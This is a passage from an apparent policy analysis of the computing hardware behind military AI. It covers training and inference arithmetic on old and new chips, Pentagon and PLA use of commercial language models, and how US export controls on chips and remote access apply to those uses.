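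The processors that run Maven, and therefore their nodes, are not public, but officials say they need more of them. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, told the conference that Harper covered that computing was one of the department's biggest challenges, because it cannot train models on classified data in commercial data centres. The Pentagon has asked Congress to fund "AI Arsenal", a programme of government-owned, contractor-run data centres, along with container-sized ones for troops in the field. *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) describes a plan to run CoreWeave's AI cloud inside data centres approved for secret work. CoreWeave rents out Nvidia accelerators, so the chips are probably 7 nm or newer.

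The Pentagon could hardly have made such chips under its own security rules. The National Academies committee wrote that a military AI supercomputer begun around 2018 with custom chips would have had to use 90 nm, the most advanced node in the Pentagon's trusted-foundry programme at the time. This appears to conflict with BAE's 45 nm chips, which came from IBM's trusted foundry. But even 45 nm would have been far behind commercial accelerators.

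Searching images is probably a modest part of the computing load. Photographing 10 million square kilometres, about the area of the United States, at half a metre per pixel produces 40 trillion pixels. Running the large detector from the drone example over all of them in a day would require a peak speed of about 1,500 TOPS, which is less than one H100 provides and about what 16 of Google's 28 nm TPUs provide. Searching a thousand live high-definition video feeds at 30 images a second would take much more, about 100 H100s or more than 2,000 of the old TPUs, which together would use over twice as much power as the H100s. A rich country could run either installation. Training the models and running language models for intelligence analysts need more computing power than searching images.

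China is trying to build similar systems, but there are no public figures on their users, targets or processors to compare with Maven's. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026) draws on PLA purchase notices for software to identify targets on land, at sea, in the air and in space, combine sensor data and advise commanders. Many are for short projects with small budgets, so they are better evidence of experiments than of a working system on Maven's scale. Bresnick argues that computer vision often doesn't require advanced chips, which fits the estimate above. He thinks a shortage of advanced chips would hurt the PLA more in combining sensor data, supporting decisions and running large language models.

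## Training and running large models for military use

Training a large language model takes so much computation that it can be infeasible on older chips. Running the model takes far less, and chips several generations old can do it. An armed force can therefore use a model it could not have trained, as both the American and Chinese militaries do.

### The arithmetic of a training run

For each token in the training text, the computer does about six operations per parameter: two to run the text through the network and four to work out how the parameter should change. The total is roughly

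training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model with 500 billion parameters that trains on 33 trillion tokens needs about 10²⁶ FLOP, or a hundred trillion trillion operations. The number of chips for the job is

chips needed = total FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds)

Meta reported 38 to 43 per cent utilisation when it trained Llama 3 on up to 16,384 H100s, so 40 per cent is a realistic assumption. An H100 can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, it would perform 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ = 3.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, so completing a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in that time would take about 29,000 H100s.

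The table repeats the calculation for other Nvidia chips. The last column uses the largest training run that the research institute Epoch AI knows of, xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Speeds are peak ratings for 16-bit arithmetic without skipping zeros, except for the M40, which has to use 32-bit numbers.

| Chip | Node | Peak speed (trillion FLOP per second) | Power (W) | Chips for 10²⁶ FLOP | Power for those chips (MW) | Chips for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
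|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M40 (2015) | 28 nm | 7 | 250 | 4.1 million | 1,030 | 21 million |
| V100 (2017) | 12 nm | 125 | 300 | 230,000 | 69 | 1.2 million |
| A100 (2020) | 7 nm | 312 | 400 | 93,000 | 37 | 460,000 |
| H100 (2022) | 4 nm | 989 | 700 | 29,000 | 20 | 146,000 |
| B200 (2024) | 4 nm | 2,250 | 1,000 | 13,000 | 13 | 64,000 |

Today's largest training runs probably use more computing than Grok 4's, which dates from July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train frontier models, the most capable of their time, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest data centre in Epoch AI's records, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, it could repeat the Grok 4 run in three weeks.

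The power figures cover only the chips, but servers, networks and cooling also need electricity. That data centre has a capacity of 1.1 gigawatts, or about 1,600 watts for each H100-equivalent. The comparison is rough because the site uses Amazon's own chips rather than H100s.

A rich government that badly wanted the model could afford the electricity to train it on old chips. Running 4.1 million M40s for 100 days would take about 2.5 billion kilowatt-hours, which would cost 150 million dollars at 6 cents each, compared with 3 million dollars for the H100s. But the government would also have to obtain the M40s and get them to work together.

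### How much of the gap comes from design

The H100 does 50 times as much arithmetic per watt as the M40, mostly for reasons that have little to do with the node. Nvidia's P100 of 2016, a 16 nm chip, did 21 trillion 16-bit operations per second at 300 watts. A year later the V100 did 125 trillion at the same power, on a 12 nm process that only refined the 16 nm one. Nearly all of this sixfold gain came from new circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers in one step. Switching from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers contributed roughly another factor of two. That leaves about a factor of four for smaller nodes and all other improvements.

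An estimate based on Google's first TPU is less favourable to old nodes. That 28 nm chip performed 1.2 trillion 8-bit operations per second per watt. If 16-bit floating-point arithmetic takes about six times as much energy, a similar chip for training might reach 0.2 trillion. The run of 10²⁶ FLOP would then need 145 megawatts, seven times as much as the H100s would need. Both estimates are rough, but a well-designed 28 nm machine would probably need four to seven times the power of an H100 machine, not 50 times.

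The number of chips needed is a bigger problem. The H100 has ten times as many transistors as the M40 in an area only a third larger, and designers cannot fit that many on a 28 nm chip of that size. If each hypothetical 28 nm training chip drew 200 watts, the run would need more than 700,000 of them.

### Memory and the links between chips

No single chip can hold a large model while it trains. Training typically takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter, which store the parameter itself, the latest correction to it and running averages of earlier corrections. A model with 500 billion parameters therefore needs 8 terabytes, the full memory of 100 H100s, 250 V100s or more than 330 M40s. The chips have to split the model among them and exchange intermediate results throughout the run.

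| Chip | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | Link to other chips in the server (GB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| M40 | 24 | 288 | 32 |
| V100 | 32 | 900 | 300 |
| H100 | 80 | 3,350 | 900 |

Smaller transistors explain only part of these gains. The V100 and H100 use high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, while the M40 uses ordinary graphics memory on the circuit board. A country that could make 4 nm logic but not this memory or packaging still could not build an H100.

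Chips must also exchange data across the whole installation. With 100 H100s for each copy of the model, 29,000 chips can train about 290 copies at once, each on different text. After every step, the copies must average their corrections to stay identical. Each chip handles 5 billion parameters, which produce 10 gigabytes of corrections at 16 bits each, and with the usual method it sends and receives about twice that amount. This takes 0.4 seconds on a network that carries 50 gigabytes per second per chip. The delay is tolerable because a step on 16 million tokens takes about 4 seconds, and engineers can reduce it by sending corrections while the chips are still calculating. On a network a tenth as fast, the exchange would take as long as the calculations.

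Breakdowns also become more frequent as the number of chips rises. Meta's Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one for every 51,000 hours of chip time. At that rate, 29,000 H100s would stop about every 1.7 hours. The 700,000 well-designed 28 nm chips would stop every four minutes and the 4 million M40s every 44 seconds, which is less time than it would take to restart them. Better software could keep the machine running when one chip fails, but nobody has shown this with millions of chips. Utilisation on such a machine would fall well below 40 per cent, so it would need more chips than the first table shows.

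The case for leading-edge chips is strong for the largest models. A buyer with 29,000 V100s could in theory finish the same training run in a little over two years, but by then the largest runs would be about 25 times bigger if growth continued at its recent pace.

### Smaller models

Some useful models need much less than 10²⁶ FLOP. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so by the formula above its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a thirtieth of the run in the example. About 960 H100s could do that in 100 days. So could 7,600 V100s, drawing 2.3 megawatts, if software could split the model across their smaller memories without slowing training too much.

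DeepSeek in fact used about 2,000 H800s, a version of the 4 nm H100 with slower links for the Chinese market. But the arithmetic suggests that a government with only middle-node chips could train a similar model, close to the best available at the end of 2024, though it could not keep up with the best models after that. How much an armed force loses by being two years behind depends on the task. The models of 2024 translated and summarized text tolerably well, but the agents that now write software and break into networks depend on much newer models.

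### Running a finished model

Running a trained model doesn't require storing or exchanging corrections to its parameters. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, which fits in the memory of two H100s, five V100s or seven M40s.

The model can read many tokens of a document at once, so its reading speed depends on how fast these chips do arithmetic. Writing speed depends mostly on memory bandwidth, as on the Jetson Orin, and for a single user it cannot exceed the bandwidth divided by the size of the model. The table assumes 40 per cent utilisation for reading and no delays in the links between chips.

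| System | Node | Power of the chips (W) | Time to read a 10,000-token report | Maximum writing speed for one user (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 M40s | 28 nm | 1,750 | 71 seconds | 14 |
| 5 V100s | 12 nm | 1,500 | 6 seconds | 32 |
| 2 H100s | 4 nm | 1,400 | 2 seconds | 48 |

For a single intelligence officer, the V100s would work almost as well as the H100s and use about the same power. Even the M40s could generate text faster than most people read, although the officer would have to wait more than a minute for an answer about a long report. The advantage of the newer chips grows with the number of users, because a chip can fetch the parameters once and use them for many requests, which makes arithmetic speed the limit again.

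The amount of computing each user needs is also rising. Some models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, and an agent may work for hours on one assignment. Relying on old chips will cost a headquarters much more if it wants hundreds of agents to search intercepted messages than if it wants a few translations.

### Commercial models in the US military

The Pentagon buys access to commercial frontier models and has not trained one of its own. The National Academies committee traced this to the years around 2018. The military research agency DARPA had recognised in 2017 that AI would become important, but the Pentagon funded various small projects while Microsoft began work on the supercomputer that became the foundation for OpenAI's ChatGPT.

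In July 2025 the Pentagon picked Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI for national security missions (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Until early 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only model authorised for classified settings, according to Fortune (2026). Jeans and Stone reported for Reuters that Palantir's Maven Smart System, the targeting and intelligence platform, used prompts and workflows that relied on Claude.

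The arrangement then broke down because Anthropic wanted its contract to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded the right to any lawful use. At the end of February 2026, President Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. The Pentagon also designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district judge ruled against the designation in August, but a month later Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that an appeals court had sided with the Pentagon.

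By then the Pentagon had found other suppliers. It had announced agreements with eight companies: the model developers OpenAI, Google, Reflection and SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI), the chip designer Nvidia, and the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Oracle. The *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), from Senator Warren's office, dates the announcement to 1 May 2026. Under the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, all eight will provide AI on the department's Impact Level 6 and 7 networks, which handle classified data.

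Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models and that Maven had moved months earlier. He also said that relying on one model had been a mistake (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Pentagon stopped using Claude altogether in early October. It had planned to finish the move by the end of August, but Claude was part of too many systems, according to the Korean report *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), which draws on the BBC.

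A source close to Palantir had told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models". The delay suggests that rebuilding the software around a model takes longer than installing a new model. None of these accounts gives a chip shortage as a cause.

GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for unclassified work, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. ChatGPT and Grok joined it on 31 August 2026, with approval for sensitive but unclassified data, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). The War Department reported that more than 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil in its first five months and entered tens of millions of prompts.

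Those numbers allow a rough estimate of the computing load. If users entered 50 million prompts, each with 5,000 tokens of input and output, and the model used 200 billion parameters per token, the total would be 10²³ FLOP, a thousandth of the training run in the example. At 10 per cent utilisation, which allows for the slowness of generating text, about 80 H100s or 600 V100s running day and night could have handled it. Busy hours would need several times as many chips, and agents could raise the load much further. Even so, the largest armed force in the West could have served all its unclassified users with a very small fraction of the chips that trained the model.

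Software and access rules seem to limit these users more than chips do. One official told Vincent that Claude on a home computer could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems, because GenAI.mil did not let the official build agents or connect the model to an inbox. However, the War Department had reported in May that users had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents. Both accounts can be true if access varies between offices, or if "agent" on GenAI.mil means little more than a saved set of instructions.

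The Pentagon has not published which chips run its models. They are probably leading-edge chips, because its partners include Nvidia and several of the largest cloud companies, whose current AI servers mostly use chips of the 5 nm class or smaller. Details of the contracts are also scarce. Biddle (2026) explained in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that The Intercept had to sue to get records of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

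### What the Chinese military has asked for

The PLA also turns to commercial models. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick of Georgetown's CSET (April 2026), draws on thousands of AI-related purchase notices that the PLA published over three years. In these notices, the PLA asked for systems with models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, iFlytek and other Chinese companies.

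In August 2025, one unit sought a DeepSeek model for translation, summaries, document writing, flight-path analysis and image comparison. Another notice asked for a DeepSeek-based system to command groups of unmanned vehicles. In March 2025, a unit in Anhui Province sought a cyberwarfare training range that would connect to DeepSeek and help with attacks and network intrusion. A further notice covered propaganda and "psychological attack". Bresnick suggests that the PLA may be especially interested in AI advice for commanders because its officers lack combat experience and Chinese strategists doubt those officers could keep up in a fast war.

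The study also gives three examples of requests for American hardware.

| Date | Request | Node of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 10 million core hours on a supercomputer, from a supplier able to offer V100s or A100s | 12 or 7 nm |
| May 2025 | Sixteen H100s for a research laboratory | 4 nm |
| July 2025 | A server with H20s to simulate a "demonstration and verification system" | 4 nm |

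These requests are far too small for training a frontier model, but they are well suited to adapting one that is already trained. Sixteen H100s would need about 500 years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. They could further train a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens of specialised text, which takes about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, in 18 hours. The parameters and corrections would take up 1.1 of their 1.3 terabytes of memory. Sixteen V100s could do the arithmetic in six days, but they have less than half the memory this needs, so the laboratory would have to use a method that adjusts only a small part of the model.

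The PLA laboratory wanted the H100s so it could use DeepSeek-70B and Alibaba's Qwen-32B to study electromagnetic and infrared characteristics, which determine how an object appears to radar and heat sensors. DeepSeek-70B is probably the 70-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek made by retraining one of Meta's Llama models on the output of DeepSeek's own larger model.

In the 2024 notice, by contrast, the unit would accept V100s, which were already seven years old, so it did not need leading-edge chips for that job. Ten million core hours is also a modest amount, equal to about six weeks on a cluster with 10,000 processor cores.

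McFaul and Bresnick counted hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware in purchase notices between 2023 and 2026. A notice records what a unit asked for, but it does not prove that anyone delivered the chips or that the system worked. McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that they cannot judge the scale of the PLA's use of American chips from these documents, and many of the notices require Chinese technology. They were also arguing for tighter restrictions, so their examples may not be typical. But units with the most secret work may not publish notices at all.

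The chips used to train the models probably matter more to the PLA than the few it has tried to buy. DeepSeek trained on Nvidia hardware, and Bresnick writes that ByteDance and Alibaba use advanced American chips in data centres outside China. Once a company publishes a model, any PLA unit can copy it and run it on whatever chips the unit has. The PLA therefore depends indirectly on leading-edge chips, although Chinese firms are trying to end that dependence. Zhipu, for example, has released a model that it trained on domestic chips.

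The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (November 2026) warns that both training and running advanced models could support weapons development and cyberattacks.

### Simulating weapons

Armed forces used supercomputers long before language models existed. A simulation of a hypersonic missile, for example, divides the surrounding air into millions or billions of small cells and calculates the pressure, temperature and flow in each, one short time step after another. If engineers halve the width of the cells, they need eight times as many cells and twice as many time steps, so

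work ∝ (1 / cell width)⁴

and the job takes 16 times as much computing. McGuire (2025), in *Protecting the Foundation*, told a US congressional hearing that advanced chips have critical uses in modelling nuclear and hypersonic systems. He did not specify how advanced they have to be.

History suggests that much of this work can be done on old chips. The United States stopped nuclear test explosions in 1992 and turned to simulation to check its ageing warheads. In 1997 its main computer for this, ASCI Red, used more than 9,000 Intel processors of the 350 nm generation to do a little over 1 trillion 64-bit operations per second. A single H100 can do 34 trillion. The engineers who designed the warheads had even less computing power, though they could run test explosions.

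Modern machines allow much finer simulations. El Capitan, the American supercomputer for nuclear weapons, uses AMD's MI300A, a 5 nm-generation chip. In 2024 it reached 1.74 × 10¹⁸ operations per second at about 30 megawatts. China's Sunway TaihuLight, the world's fastest supercomputer from 2016 to 2018, reached 9.3 × 10¹⁶ at 15 megawatts, reportedly with Chinese-designed 28 nm processors. Matching El Capitan would take 19 TaihuLights and nearly 290 megawatts.

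But 19 times the computing power only halves the width of the cells, according to the formula above. Weapons designers with one TaihuLight could accept coarser results and check them against wind-tunnel and flight tests, or wait 19 days for a simulation that El Capitan finishes in one day. Waiting is a real disadvantage when they want to compare thousands of designs, but it doesn't stop them from developing a weapon in the way that a lack of chips can stop a lab from training a frontier model.

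The best-known dispute over chips for this work concerned Phytium, a Chinese processor designer. In April 2021 The Washington Post reported that its chips powered a supercomputer at the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Center, a military institute that simulated the heat and drag on hypersonic vehicles. Phytium had designed the chips with American software, and TSMC had made them in Taiwan. The next day the US government put Phytium and six other Chinese supercomputing organisations on its trade blacklist, and TSMC reportedly stopped taking new orders from the company. Phytium's server processors at the time were 16 nm and 28 nm chips, so the dispute concerned middle and mature nodes.

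The newest AI chips may even be a poor choice for such simulations. Rounding errors build up over millions of time steps, so engineers generally use 64-bit numbers, while AI works well with 16 bits or fewer. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, a 4 nm AI chip from 2025, can do only about 1.3 trillion 64-bit operations per second, a sixth as many as the 12 nm V100. Weapons laboratories may increasingly have to buy separate chips for language models and detailed physical simulations.

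## What US export controls cover and which military uses they reach

An ordinary company in China can buy a Jetson Orin, or the 90 nm FPGA used in the Tornado-S rocket, without an American export licence. It would need a licence to buy a Blackwell GPU, and the US government would almost certainly refuse. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces these rules at the Commerce Department, considers how fast a chip calculates, how advanced the factory is, who the buyer is and how the buyer will use the goods. The restrictions on China mainly cover the computing behind large AI models and do not cover most of the chips inside weapons. The United States and its allies restrict almost every chip exported to Russia.

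### How BIS measures a chip

BIS gives each chip a score called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillion operations per second × bits per number

An H100 does 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and about twice as many 8-bit ones, so its TPP is about 15,800 in either format. BIS uses the highest result and ignores the extra speed that a chip gains by skipping zeros. It then divides the score by the chip's area:

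performance density = TPP / area in square millimetres

Only area with fin-shaped or newer transistors counts, and most foundries introduced those at 16 or 14 nm. The H100 measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19. Since November 2023, BIS has applied these thresholds to data-centre chips:

| Requirement for sales to China | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | 4,800 or more | Any |
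| Licence | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Licence, or advance notice to BIS | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Licence, or advance notice to BIS | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

The density test stops a company from selling a fast chip in pieces to stay under the limit on total processing performance (TPP). A quarter of an H100 would have a TPP of about 4,000, but its density would still be 19, so the seller would need a licence.

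Mature-node chips fall far short of these thresholds. Google's first TPU, a well-designed 28 nm chip, has a TPP of 736, so a package would need seven of them to pass 4,800. Chinese firms could build such a package themselves, and the Congressional Research Service lists grouping mature-node chips as a possible way around the controls.

BIS exempts chips with a TPP below 4,800 if their makers neither design nor market them for data centres. The largest Jetson Orin has a TPP of about 1,100, and the newer Jetson Thor, which has a leading-edge chip, reaches about 4,100. The exemption therefore covers the computers best suited to drones.

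Much older rules cover military electronics, but they mainly restrict rugged chips. Exporters need a licence for many chips that are rated to work from −55 to 125 °C or hardened against high doses of radiation. The FPGA in the Tornado-S rocket is neither. An FPGA also needs a licence if it has more than 700 input and output pins or very fast data links, and the rocket's chip has 208 pins in all.

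### Factories and their tools

Controls on finished chips would achieve little if China could easily make the same chips at home. Since October 2022, American suppliers have needed a licence to send almost anything to a Chinese fab that they know makes logic chips at 16/14 nm or below, DRAM with a half-pitch of 18 nm or less, or flash storage with 128 layers or more. American engineers also need a licence to service machines in those fabs.

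The 16/14 nm threshold is a reasonable limit on computing power, since the V100 and IBM's NorthPole, both 12 nm chips just past it, can run language models well. In *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework*, Triolo, a consultant who advises companies on China, objects that nobody in the industry considered 16/14 nm advanced even in 2022, when the leading fabs were making 7 and 5 nm chips. Triolo is right about the industry's view.

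Some chipmaking machines can make more than one generation of chips. Deep-ultraviolet lithography machines print circuit patterns with light of 193 nm wavelength or longer. The best of them can make 28 nm chips with one exposure for most layers, and a fab can use the same machines to make 7 nm chips by exposing the critical layers several times. BIS therefore controls some tools directly, in addition to applying controls that depend on what the fab produces. In 2024 it added "node-agnostic" tools, which work for both old and new chips, according to the Congressional Research Service. Much other mature-node technology remained available to China in September 2025.

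US export controls also cover many goods made in other countries. Under the foreign direct product rule, an advanced chip made by TSMC in Taiwan can need an American licence because the factory uses American technology, as practically every advanced factory does.

### Buyers and uses

A chip with a low score can still need a licence. Sellers need one to supply nearly all American goods, however simple, to organisations on BIS's Entity List. Phytium, which designed processors for China's hypersonic simulations, has been on that list since 2021. Sellers also need a licence for many goods if they know a Chinese buyer will use them for military purposes.

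These rules depend on the buyer's name and the seller's knowledge, so buyers can easily avoid them by concealing the end user. The Entity List covers specific companies and named subsidiaries. When Huawei sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium in 2020, BIS did not list Honor, which then resumed partnerships with American firms. A distributor that sells FPGAs to a trading company may not know that the next customer makes missiles.

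Advanced computing chips are controlled more strictly. Since November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply them if the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the buyer itself is located.

### Rule changes from October 2022 to May 2026

The first rule, in October 2022, required a licence only for chips with both a TPP of at least 4,800 and links to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the arithmetic speed of the A100 and H100 but slowed the links to 400 gigabytes per second. Slower links make large training runs less efficient but don't prevent them. DeepSeek, for example, trained its V3 model on H800s.

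In October 2023 BIS dropped the link test and added performance density, which brought both chips under the controls. Nvidia then designed the H20, whose TPP of 2,368 and density of about 2.9 are just under the lower thresholds of 2,400 and 3.2. It does arithmetic at 15 per cent of the H100's speed, so a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days would take about 194,000 H20s instead of 29,000 H100s. But the rules were written around training, and they still allowed the sale of the H20, which is a good inference chip. Its memory delivers 4,000 gigabytes per second, more than the H100's, so two H20s could generate up to 57 tokens a second for one user with a 70-billion-parameter model, compared with 48 for two H100s.

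BIS closed that gap in April 2025 without changing the thresholds, by sending letters telling Nvidia and other chipmakers that such products needed licences. Four months later it approved sales of the H20 and a similar AMD chip to China, on terms that gave the US government 15 per cent of the proceeds.

In December 2025 the Trump administration opened a licensing path for the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory. In January 2026 BIS issued a rule that it would consider applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 meets both conditions, though its TPP is more than three times the level at which BIS requires a licence.

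By the end of May, BIS had approved exports of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, which had asked for 3.4 million, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). Tencent received approval for 150,000 and Alibaba for 75,000. Both are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) adds that some buyers were added to the list only after BIS had approved their licences, and that it was unclear how many chips had reached China. If all the approved chips were H200s and reached China, they would have more computing power than the largest data centre in Epoch AI's records.

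Meanwhile, exporters had become unsure whether the controls still covered Chinese-owned companies in other countries. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a planned worldwide licensing system, had moved the headquarters test to a different part of the regulations. When the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, some companies asked whether the test had lapsed too (Tech Times, *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole*, 2026). An anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" circulated in Washington on 29 May 2026.

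Two days later, the Bureau of Industry and Security stated in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the test still applied to Chinese-owned companies wherever they were. The guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they had already received without a licence, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports of advanced computing*.

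### The Nvidia affair and the rule on remote access

A company can train a model on chips it doesn't own by renting computing time, for example from a data centre in Malaysia. Until November 2026, BIS enforced no specific limit on how much a Chinese company could rent.

Congress was by then paying close attention to Nvidia's business in South-East Asia. According to the Associated Press' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026), US authorities are conducting a criminal investigation into Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and Nvidia customer, over allegations that it diverted advanced chips to Chinese companies.

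At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang said he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but he said Nvidia had complied with the controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) called the new Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule on remote access the first policy response to the affair. Officials had probably started drafting it earlier, since it appeared within days of the resignation and covers much more than Megaspeed. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau attributes the rule's text to the Treasury and the National Security Council.

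Executive Order 14434 introduced "Super Intelligence" (SI) as the government's new term for AI, and the rule uses it where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence". The term does not refer to machines more intelligent than people.

The rule took effect on 19 November. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another arms-embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million, in one data centre or several that work as a unit. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

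That threshold equals about 760 H100s or 330 Blackwell B200s. At 40 per cent utilisation, 760 H100s would need more than ten years for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, so the rule affects frontier training. The same H100s could repeat DeepSeek V3's training in about four months. The limit is generous for inference, since about 80 H100s could have served the early users of the Pentagon's GenAI.mil, and the threshold is more than nine times that number.

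The Bureau of Industry and Security exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose products or videos for users. The same GPUs can train a language model, so the exemption depends on data centres knowing what their customers run. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is an American-owned company whose supplier meets reporting requirements.

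Foundries already had to presume that a logic chip at 16/14 nm or below was a restricted data-centre chip. The rule also leaves designers from restricted countries fewer ways to overcome that presumption, which makes it harder for a Chinese company to order accelerators from TSMC through a third country.

### Four chips under the rules

The table shows how the rules apply to chips for different military uses, assuming that the buyer is Chinese and not on the Entity List, and that the seller does not know of a military purpose.

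| Chip | Military use | TPP | Sale to China | Sale to Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altera Cyclone II FPGA, 90 nm | Gyroscope of a guided rocket | Below 1 | No licence | Prohibited in practice |
| Jetson AGX Orin, 8 nm | Image recognition on drones | About 1,100 | No licence | Prohibited in practice |
| H20, 4 nm | Running language models | 2,368 | Licence since April 2025 | Prohibited in practice |
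| Blackwell B200, 4 nm | Training and running the largest models | 36,000 | Licence, with refusal the default | Prohibited in practice |

The first two rows contain the chips that investigators have found in weapons. A supplier would need a licence to sell even the FPGA to a missile factory on the Entity List, but a reseller could buy it legally and pass it on. Node size is also a poor guide to whether a chip needs a licence, since the Orin is leading-edge by the National Academies' definition but doesn't need one.

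Whether the H20 can be exported to China has depended heavily on the policy at the time. Between late 2023 and 2026, BIS allowed exports of the chip, then restricted them, then licensed them, although the chip stayed the same. BIS has barred exports of Blackwell GPUs to China throughout, and since November the rules have also limited how many a Chinese company can rent abroad.

### The Common High Priority List for Russia

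For Russia, the United States, the European Union, Britain and Japan instead drew up the Common High Priority List, based on parts that Ukraine recovered from Russian weapons. The February 2024 version has 50 customs codes in four tiers. The four codes in the first tier cover almost all integrated circuits, including processors, controllers, memory and amplifiers. The lower tiers add items such as radio and navigation equipment, capacitors, transistors, ball bearings and machine tools.

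None of these codes has a speed threshold. A three-dollar microcontroller and a B200 can share the same code, because a missile factory's main concern is whether it can get the part at all. The list is a guide for exporters, banks and customs officers, while each government's own sanctions make the sales illegal. The Tornado-S rocket's FPGA belongs in the first tier. A complete Jetson module may fall under a different code from the processor inside it, possibly the third-tier code for data-processing units, so an inspector who looks only for loose chips could miss it.

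The allies could hardly apply such a list to China. Russia was a very small chip market before the war, whereas China buys roughly a third of the world's chips and builds them into phones, cars and appliances for other countries. China also has its own mature-node factories, so losing access to foreign microcontrollers would hurt its manufacturers much more than its missile programmes.

### Whether the controls touch Chinese military power

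Zhou Chenming, a researcher at the Yuan Wang military think tank in Beijing, thinks the controls don't reach the PLA's weapons. After BIS tightened the rules in October 2023, he said in the South China Morning Post's *New US export limits on AI chips won’t affect PLA immediately* that weapons in service run mostly on "regular 45-nm and 28-nm chips" and do not need an A100 or H100. A year earlier, Liu's *Tech war* reported a similar view from analysts, who said the PLA was well behind the civilian sector in its use of chips.

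Zhou named no weapons and cited no data, so his nanometre figures are hard to check. He is very probably right about guidance systems, since Russian missiles use even older chips. But Zhou was talking about weapons the PLA already has. He added that the military also needs supercomputers and language models, and that China had developed substitutes for the restricted chips, as Huawei had with its Kirin 9000s. The Kirin is a 7 nm phone processor, so it is weak evidence that China could replace tens of thousands of data-centre accelerators.

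In the same article, Federico Mantellassi of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy predicted that more advanced chips would make autonomous weapons more accurate and capable. Even if he is right, the controls do little to prevent this, because they do not restrict the Jetson and Chinese companies design their own processors for cars and cameras.

Jensen Huang argues that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of the security risk. Nvidia earns money from sales to China, so he has an interest in making this claim. McFaul and Bresnick counter by citing PLA purchase notices for Nvidia hardware. Russia also built American FPGAs into its missiles for years, despite similar risks.

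Still, Huang's argument has some force for computers that must work during a war. A command centre that depends on American accelerators could lose its supply of spares. Nvidia also announced in November that it would require some data centres outside the United States to use a tool that verifies where their chips are, which a cautious army would not want in a command centre. His argument is much weaker for training, because an army can keep using a model after losing access to the chips that trained it.

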